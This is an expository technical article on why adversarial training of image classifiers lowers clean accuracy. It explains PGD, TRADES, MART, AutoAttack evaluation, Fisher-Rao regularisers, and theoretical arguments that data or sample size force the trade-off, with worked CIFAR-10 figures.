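# The robustness and clean-accuracy trade-off in adversarial training, and regularisers based on the Fisher-Rao norm

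## What adversarial training is and how its accuracy cost is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, resist small input changes chosen to make it fail. The model learns from images that an attack algorithm alters during training to fool it, either alongside or instead of ordinary images. The method has held up better than most other defences. Croce and Hein (2020) tested more than 50 published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and the most robust ones used some form of adversarial training.

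A network that has gone through adversarial training usually classifies unaltered images less accurately than the same network after ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the data themselves, a shortage of training examples, the loss function that training minimises, or the complexity of the network. Several remedies add a penalty, known as a regulariser, to the loss function. Two of these regularisers are named Fisher-Rao, after the statisticians Ronald Fisher and C. R. Rao.

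Most experiments on the subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing.

### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Ordinary training offers almost no protection against such inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts with ViT-B, an image classifier with 85 million weights. Before adversarial training, ViT-B classified 96.26% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% under each of four attacks.

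The limit is the attack budget, written ε, and it needs a way of measuring the size of a change. Let δ be the list of changes to every number in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so δ has 3,072 entries. Two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so it limits the combined size of all the changes. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a common ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is enough to move one value by 127 steps out of 255, or all of them by a little over 2. Neither set of allowed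 changes contains the other, because moving every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, and moving one value by 127 steps far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

Robustness figures therefore mean little without the norm and the budget. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 models from the same 2020 paper, one trained for the ℓ∞ norm and the other for the ℓ2 norm. Under attack, the first still classified 53.42% of test images correctly at a budget of 8/255, and the second 67.68% at a budget of 0.5. Because the norms and budgets differ, these figures don't show which training worked better.

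The threat model consists of the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send in images and read the outputs, or reuse adversarial examples made for another network. The usual threat model is a white-box attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for "a change nobody would notice", since a slight rotation of a photograph can exceed the budget without troubling a human viewer.

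### The min-max objective and one step of PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a number measuring how wrong the model is, small on average over images x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

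The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. If the loss were small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximate attack instead.

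The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise the loss, and then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

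$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. (The name says descent although the attack climbs the loss.)

If a colour value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the attack can move the value anywhere between 112 and 128. PGD usually starts at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient there is positive, the first step raises the value to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the second step would raise it to 129, so the projection sets it back to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because the image's other 3,071 values have also changed, the third step lowers the value to 126. PGD-k takes k such steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with these settings and seven steps.

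After the attack, training updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions when the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

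A one-step attack is not enough for training at this budget. In the same experiments, networks trained on FGSM images with ε = 8 overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. PGD's extra steps require much more computation, though, and adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

### The losses of PGD-AT, TRADES and MART

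The three standard versions of adversarial training differ in the loss they put into this scheme. All three start from the network's raw class scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each of K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, $\mathrm{CE}(p,y) = -\log p_y$. It is zero when the model gives the correct class y a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities,

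$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

and is zero only when they agree. Write p(x) for the prediction on the clean image and p(x′) for the prediction on the attacked one. Per image, the losses are then:

$$\text{PGD-AT:}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)$$

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

$$\text{MART:}\quad \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

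PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues: cross-entropy on attacked images and nothing else. The network never sees a clean image as such.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES. The first term of its loss rewards accuracy on the clean image, and the second penalises the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. These terms follow from the paper's division of a classifier's errors into two kinds, and the weight β sets the balance between them. The attack also changes, maximising the KL term and ignoring the label. It must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

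MART is the work of Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They took a network with 87% accuracy on its training images and separated out the 13% it got wrong, along with an equally large group it got right. Then they retrained it, leaving one group or the other free of attacks. Sparing the misclassified images made the final robustness drop drastically, while sparing the correctly classified ones barely mattered. MART accordingly multiplies the KL penalty by $1-p_y(x)$, which is large when the model is unsure of or wrong about the clean image. It also uses a boosted cross-entropy,

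$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big),$$

whose second term punishes confidence in the strongest wrong class.

PGD-AT, TRADES and MART can assign very different losses to the same image. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and an attack changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0). Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 before the attack and 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 after it, so the prediction flips from the first class to the second. The clean cross-entropy is 0.41, the attacked cross-entropy is 1.41, and the KL divergence is 0.42. The PGD-AT loss is the attacked cross-entropy, 1.41. The TRADES loss with β = 6 is 0.41 + 6 × 0.42 = 2.93, most of it from the change in prediction. The MART loss with β = 6 is 3.35, with about 2.50 from the boosted cross-entropy and about 0.84 from the down-weighted KL term.

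Notation differs between papers, so the symbols are easy to confuse. The weight β appears as 1/λ in the paper by Zhang and colleagues and as λ in the MART paper. Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, write β and set it to 6 for both TRADES and MART in their main experiments. They use λ for the weight on attacked images in a mixture of clean and attacked cross-entropy, where λ = 0 is ordinary training and λ = 1 is PGD-AT.

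### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and it can be counted directly. Robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a specified attack with a specified perturbation budget. An attack can fail on an image either because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower the measurement.

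FGSM takes a single step and is the weakest of the common attacks. PGD-k is stronger and gets stronger as k increases. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled, is stronger still. If a result breaks this order, one of the attacks has probably failed. The table gives accuracies in percent for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES, which is practically the same).

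| Model and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Longer PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, PGD-AT | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | – | 44.04 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | – | 56.61 | 56.43 (1,000 steps) | 53.08 |
| ViT-B, PGD-AT | 85.04 | – | 43.60 | 42.96 (100 steps) | 41.16 |

The first row is Mądry and colleagues' model, the second is Zhang and colleagues' model, and the third is the 2026 ViT-B after adversarial training of all its weights. The AutoAttack figures for the first two rows come from Croce and Hein, who also measured 87.14% clean accuracy for the first.

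Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the TRADES model's measured robust accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, and switching to AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.35. PGD in its usual form therefore misses some adversarial examples even with many more steps. Weak attacks can greatly overstate robustness. Under an older attack called L-BFGS, the same model still classified 81.58% of test images correctly. Attacks with the same name can also differ in their settings. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD-20 with a smaller step size than Mądry and colleagues had used, and measured 47.04% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' defence, compared with 45.8% in the original paper.

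Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which has to suit every model and often suits none. The other lies in the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is near 1 and every other $p_i$ is near 0, so the whole expression vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. Large logits alone can cause this. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its decisions, and so doesn't change its true robustness, but it can make the attack fail.

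AutoAttack deals with each of these problems. Its first component, Auto-PGD, begins with a large step of 2ε, halves it whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. The second component is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where w is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits of all. Multiplying every logit by the same constant changes the top and the bottom of the fraction alike, so the trick with large logits no longer works. (The version in AutoAttack aims at nine specific wrong classes in turn.) The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision instead of the most damaging change within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random alterations and keeps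 those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. On the PGD-AT model in the table the best single component left 44.28% standing and the four together 44.04%, so they failed on slightly different images.

AutoAttack's settings are all fixed in advance, so the inventors of a defence can't tune them in their own favour. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models (those without built-in randomness) and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8, and one CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, though they did not call it the ultimate attack, and it has become the usual standard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack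 Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 defences by then. It gave each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack, since other attacks sometimes reduce accuracy slightly further.

### One network, trained both ways

The accuracy cost is clean accuracy after ordinary training minus clean accuracy after adversarial training, with the same network and data. Both must match because a wider network or extra training images would change clean accuracy on their own. Yin and Ruan define the corresponding gap in loss and also keep the number of passes through the training data equal.

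Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10. The network classified 95.29% of the unperturbed test images correctly after ordinary training and 85.49% after PGD-AT. The accuracy cost is 9.80 percentage points, and the error rate on these images roughly tripled, from 4.71% to 14.51%.

The exact size of the drop in clean accuracy depends on details of training. Mądry and colleagues had earlier reported a drop of 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%, using the same method on their own wide network, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the same architecture. The two-point difference between the two groups' runs is large in a field where new methods often claim gains of one point or less. Such gains are hard to credit unless the old and new methods shared a training set-up.

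The accuracy cost also means little without the robust accuracy. With TRADES at β = 1, WRN-34-10 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under PGD-20. At β = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. The accuracy cost rose from 6.65 to 10.37 points, while robust accuracy rose by 7.47 points. Because a method can lower its accuracy cost by accepting less robustness, a real improvement has to raise one of the two accuracies without lowering the other, under an attack strong enough to make the robust accuracy credible.

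The accuracy cost also applies to images the network was not trained on. Yin and Ruan's PGD-AT version of WRN-34-10 correctly classified 99.90% of the clean training images and 84.47% of the clean test images.

### Fisher information and the two meanings of "Fisher-Rao"

TRADES and MART both penalise a change in prediction, which requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. KL divergence is one such measure, and Fisher information gives another.

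Let a coin land heads with probability p. Fisher information measures how fast the distribution of outcomes changes as p changes. To compute it, take the logarithm of the probability of each outcome, find its rate of change in p, square that rate, and average over the outcomes. For heads the logarithm is log p and its rate of change is 1/p. For tails it is log(1 − p), with rate −1/(1 − p). The average of the squares is

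$$I(p) = p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The Fisher information $I(p)$ is 4 at p = 0.50 and about 51 at p = 0.98. The Fisher-Rao length of a tiny change dp is $\sqrt{I(p)}\,dp$, and the length of a larger change is the sum of the lengths of its tiny pieces. From 0.50 to 0.51, the multiplier $\sqrt{I(p)}$ stays at about 2, so the length is 0.01 × 2 = 0.020. From 0.98 to 0.99, the multiplier rises from about 7 to about 10, and the length is 0.083.

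The change from 0.98 to 0.99 is about four times as long as the change from 0.50 to 0.51, though both are one percentage point. This matches how the coin behaves, since tails become half as frequent between 0.98 and 0.99, while it would take thousands of tosses to notice the change from 0.50 to 0.51. Adding up the lengths of the small steps from p to q gives exactly $2\,|\arcsin\sqrt{q} - \arcsin\sqrt{p}|$. A two-class classifier is like a coin whose bias depends on the image, and this result agrees with the formula for such classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021).

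In research on adversarial training, "Fisher-Rao" refers to two different objects, and paper titles do little to distinguish them.

One is a distance between predictions. Picot and colleagues hold the weights fixed and change the image from x to x′, which moves the prediction from p(x) to p(x′). The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between these two predictions, measured as in the coin example. Their regulariser, FIRE, replaces the KL divergence in the TRADES loss with the square of this distance.

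The other is a measure of the size of the weights. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, proposed it as a gauge of how complex a network is, without any attack in view. They define

$$\|\theta\|_{\mathrm{fr}}^2 = \langle \theta,\, I(\theta)\,\theta\rangle, \qquad I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell \otimes \nabla_\theta \ell\big],$$

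where ℓ is the loss on one example and I(θ) is a table of the average products of its gradient entries, the counterpart for millions of weights of the single number I(p) for the coin. Multiplied out, the definition reduces to $\mathbb{E}[(\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell)^2]$: for each example, multiply every weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, add up the products, square the sum, and average over examples. The result is one number for the whole network. Liang and colleagues point out that it is not strictly a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. Yin and Ruan derived their regulariser, LOAT, from this quantity.

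The distance compares a network's predictions on an image before and after an attack. If the attack leaves the prediction unchanged, the distance is zero whatever the weights are, but the network's Fisher-Rao norm can still be large.

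## The view that the data force a choice

On one view, the loss of clean accuracy comes from the images themselves. Some patterns in the data predict the label well, but a small attack can reverse them. A classifier that ignores these patterns is more robust but less accurate. If this view is right, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different functions, so no training method, extra data or larger network can remove the trade-off entirely.

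### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial problem in which this provably happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, known as features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

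The first feature equals the label with probability p, here 0.95. Each of the others is the label times a small strength η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

When d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, about 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is about 99.9% accurate, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

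An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The accuracy of the classifier that averages them drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, although each weak feature has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy.

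Tsipras and colleagues proved that the choice of loss determines which of these classifiers training finds. When η is at least 4/√d, training a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) to minimise the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss instead puts zero weight on every weak feature and gives 95% for both, which lowers clean accuracy by four to five points.

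### Why high clean accuracy caps robust accuracy

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits what any classifier, linear or not, can achieve by combining the two kinds of feature.

The attack gives a +1 input exactly the weak features that a −1 input would have, and vice versa. As a group, the weak features indicate the correct label on clean inputs and the wrong label under attack. Let u be the probability that, when the reliable feature and the weak features agree, the classifier predicts the label opposite to the one they indicate. Let v be the probability that, when they conflict, it predicts the label indicated by the reliable feature.

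On clean inputs the two agree with probability p, and the classifier then errs with probability u. They conflict with probability 1 − p, always because the reliable feature is wrong, and the classifier then errs with probability v:

$$\text{clean error} = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

Under attack a conflict means that the reliable feature is right, which has probability p, and the classifier is correct with probability v. Agreement means that both are wrong, so the classifier is correct only if it contradicts both:

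$$\text{robust accuracy} = (1-p)\,u + p\,v$$

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives $\frac{p^2}{1-p}u + pv$. Since p is at least one half, this is never smaller than the robust accuracy. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, it follows that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the cap is also 95%, which the reliable feature achieves on its own. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the cap by 19 points. The cap falls this quickly because conflicts make up only 5% of clean inputs but 95% of inputs under attack. A classifier with 1% clean error can therefore follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%.

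### Fragile features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the perturbation budget. A classifier given ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robust accuracy.

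Features are harder to identify in deep networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attack within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. To test whether real images contain useful, non-robust features, they built training sets in which only such features could help.

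"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that altered each CIFAR-10 training image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person the new labels mostly look wrong, such as "ship" on a clear picture of a cat. A new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly by their true labels, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class selection from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for the relabelled set and 96.6% for the original.

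In a second version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues moved every label on by one class, so that all the cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the fragile features that the tiny alterations added, and what it learned carried over to ordinary photographs.

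They also tried to remove the fragile features. To rebuild an image, they started from an unrelated training image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same values in its next-to-last layer as it did for the original. The rebuilt image keeps the features that the robust network uses and, approximately, loses the rest. The table gives accuracies in percent on the normal CIFAR-10 test set for networks trained on the original and rebuilt images.

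| Training images | Training | Clean | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images, without any attacks, produced some robustness, and the control in the last row rules out the rebuilding procedure as the reason. Ilyas and colleagues tested the robustness with up to 2,500 PGD steps, but AutoAttack did not yet exist, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

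These experiments are strong evidence that images contain predictive, fragile features and that networks use them. But giving up those features need not reduce accuracy, because a predictive feature can be redundant. Ilyas and colleagues describe two-class data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training on those data finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the perfect one. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples, since Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that don't exploit them.

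*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) is weaker evidence for the same view. It compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. None of the 18 had gone through adversarial training, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much that training reduces accuracy.

### Exact trade-off curves for Gaussian data

A trade-off can arise even when no feature is more fragile than another. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, studied a model that predicts a number instead of a class, so they measured squared error instead of accuracy. The true value is θ₀·x plus noise of variance σ², the inputs x are Gaussian, and the model predicts θ·x. Up to a scaling by the number of features, the clean error is

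$$s^2 = \sigma^2 + \|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2 .$$

The strongest ℓ2 attack moves the input along the direction of θ and adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of every error. Averaging the squares gives

$$\text{attacked error} = s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\, s + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The true weights minimise the clean error, but smaller weights limit how much an attacker can change the prediction. Javanmard and colleagues proved that every optimal trade-off between clean and attacked error has the form θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), the true weights shrunk by a common factor. With σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the true weights give a clean error of 1.00 and an attacked error of 2.05. Shrinking them to about 52% of their size gives the lowest possible attacked error, 1.76, but raises the clean error to 1.23.

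These figures are calculated from the full data distribution, so more examples can't improve them. Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training approaches this optimal curve as the number of examples per parameter grows without limit. With fewer examples than parameters, moderate adversarial training lowered the clean error.

For classification, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the exact optimum for two Gaussian classes with means +μ and −μ and the same round spread. If π is the share of the first class and the ℓ2 budget ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, the most robust classifier is

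$$\hat y(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big( x^\top\mu\,\big(1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|_2\big) - \tfrac{q}{2}\Big), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Setting ε = 0 gives the most accurate classifier. An attack in effect moves the two means towards each other by ε, which weakens the evidence in x and gives the class shares more weight.

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two classifiers are identical, so there is no trade-off. Otherwise, the decision threshold moves towards the rarer class. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data. The formula then gives 88.8% clean and 79.2% robust accuracy for the most accurate classifier, and 86.3% and 81.4% for the most robust. The whole loss in clean accuracy comes from the rare class, where the share of clean examples classified correctly falls from 62% to 35%.

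CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so this mechanism can't explain the accuracy cost there. Equal class sizes prevent a trade-off only in special cases, though. Dobriban and colleagues also analysed three classes whose means lie on a line, and found that the most robust classifier with two thresholds sometimes never predicts the middle class. For example, if three equally common classes have means −1, 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.4, keeping all three classes gives 58.9% clean and 38.6% robust accuracy, while never predicting the middle class gives 56.1% and 48.4%.

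Unequal spread has a similar effect. Ilyas and colleagues showed that, for two balanced Gaussian classes with a fixed total variance, vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks is lowest when the spread is the same in every direction. If the classes differ slightly in a direction with very little noise, that direction is highly informative, but an attacker can cross the gap with a small perturbation.

### How far the decision boundary has to move

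The Gaussian formulas describe a narrow family of data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on the trade-off for a much wider one, two classes with almost any shape. They compared the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input to its more probable class and so has the lowest possible clean error, with a classifier that has the lowest possible robust error. Write A₀ and A_ε for the regions that the two classifiers assign to the first class. Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the regions satisfies

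$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \;\le\; \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners} \\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.} \end{cases}$$

The distance here is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the other region. The proof requires the classes' probability densities to be continuous, and the gap between those densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

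This result is evidence against a large forced loss of clean accuracy, because it limits how far robustness can push the boundary. The loss should be smaller still because inputs near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class. Misclassifying them adds little error, and shifting the boundary by t adds clean error of order t². For a smooth boundary, the loss of clean accuracy should then shrink with the square of the perturbation budget ε. The two-class Gaussian example behaves this way: cutting ε from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the loss from 2.5 points to 0.04.

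As the perturbation budget shrinks, the measured drop in clean accuracy shrinks more slowly than a square law predicts. Tsipras and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and found drops of 2.56, 5.66 and 12.63 points at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubles the drop, rather than quadrupling it. A boundary with many corners could produce this growth, but so could a cause unrelated to the ideal classifiers.

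The bound is hard to apply to images because its constants depend on the number of input dimensions. In the smooth case, C₁ grows in proportion to that number, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying this by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96, while colour values run only from 0 to 1, so the bound permits almost any movement unless the remaining constant is tiny. It still improves greatly on the earlier bound of order ε^{1/(d+2)}, which is practically 1 at this dimension for any realistic budget. A companion theorem covers training on a finite sample, but it requires the sample to grow at least as fast as ε^{−3d/2}, which is more than 10^6,900 examples for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

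Morris and colleagues contrast their result with impossibility theorems for simple classifiers, and describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. But its proof covers every classifier, so the two results are compatible because of the size of the attack rather than the flexibility of the classifier. A change of 2η in each of d features is small in the ℓ∞ norm when d is large, but with η = 3/√d its Euclidean length is 6, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes in the weak features. Morris and colleagues keep the data fixed and let the attack budget shrink towards zero, and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues no longer applies once the budget falls below 2η.

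### Which assumptions image data meet

The cap on robust accuracy requires the reliable features to be wrong fairly often. Tsipras and colleagues call their choice of p = 0.95 fairly arbitrary and note that some trade-off exists for any p below 1. Its size depends heavily on p. At p = 0.99, the formula allows a classifier to have both 99% clean accuracy and 99% robust accuracy. Nobody has measured p for photographs. The relabelling experiments don't measure it because they show how much the fragile features predict on their own, not how much they add to the reliable ones.

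The proof also assumes that the attack can make one class look like the other. Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so an attack can always push some inputs across the boundary. If every image of one class were more than 2ε away from every image of another, a classifier could in principle be perfect on both clean and attacked images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the classes in common image datasets are further apart than this at the usual values of ε.

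Human vision also suggests that the data do not force a choice. A change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees in a photograph, which suggests that the visible content is enough to determine the label. Tsipras and colleagues reply first that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, some small loss of accuracy may be unavoidable near the top of the accuracy range, but it is hard to see how it could reach the ten points measured for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. Their second reply is that even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may rely on fragile features for their accuracy and lose it when adversarial training removes those features. That may well be true, but the data would then not be forcing the choice, since the loss would come from the failure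 of training to find a classifier that exists.

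## The view that the cost comes from too little data

Adversarial training might reduce clean accuracy because it has too few examples. On this view, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for ordinary photographs, but the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are not enough to find it. The loss of accuracy should then shrink as the training set grows.

### Classes lie further apart than an attack can reach

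Yang and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Attacks can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
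| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, except those involving a few duplicates and very noisy images. The closest CIFAR-10 pair is more than 6ε apart.

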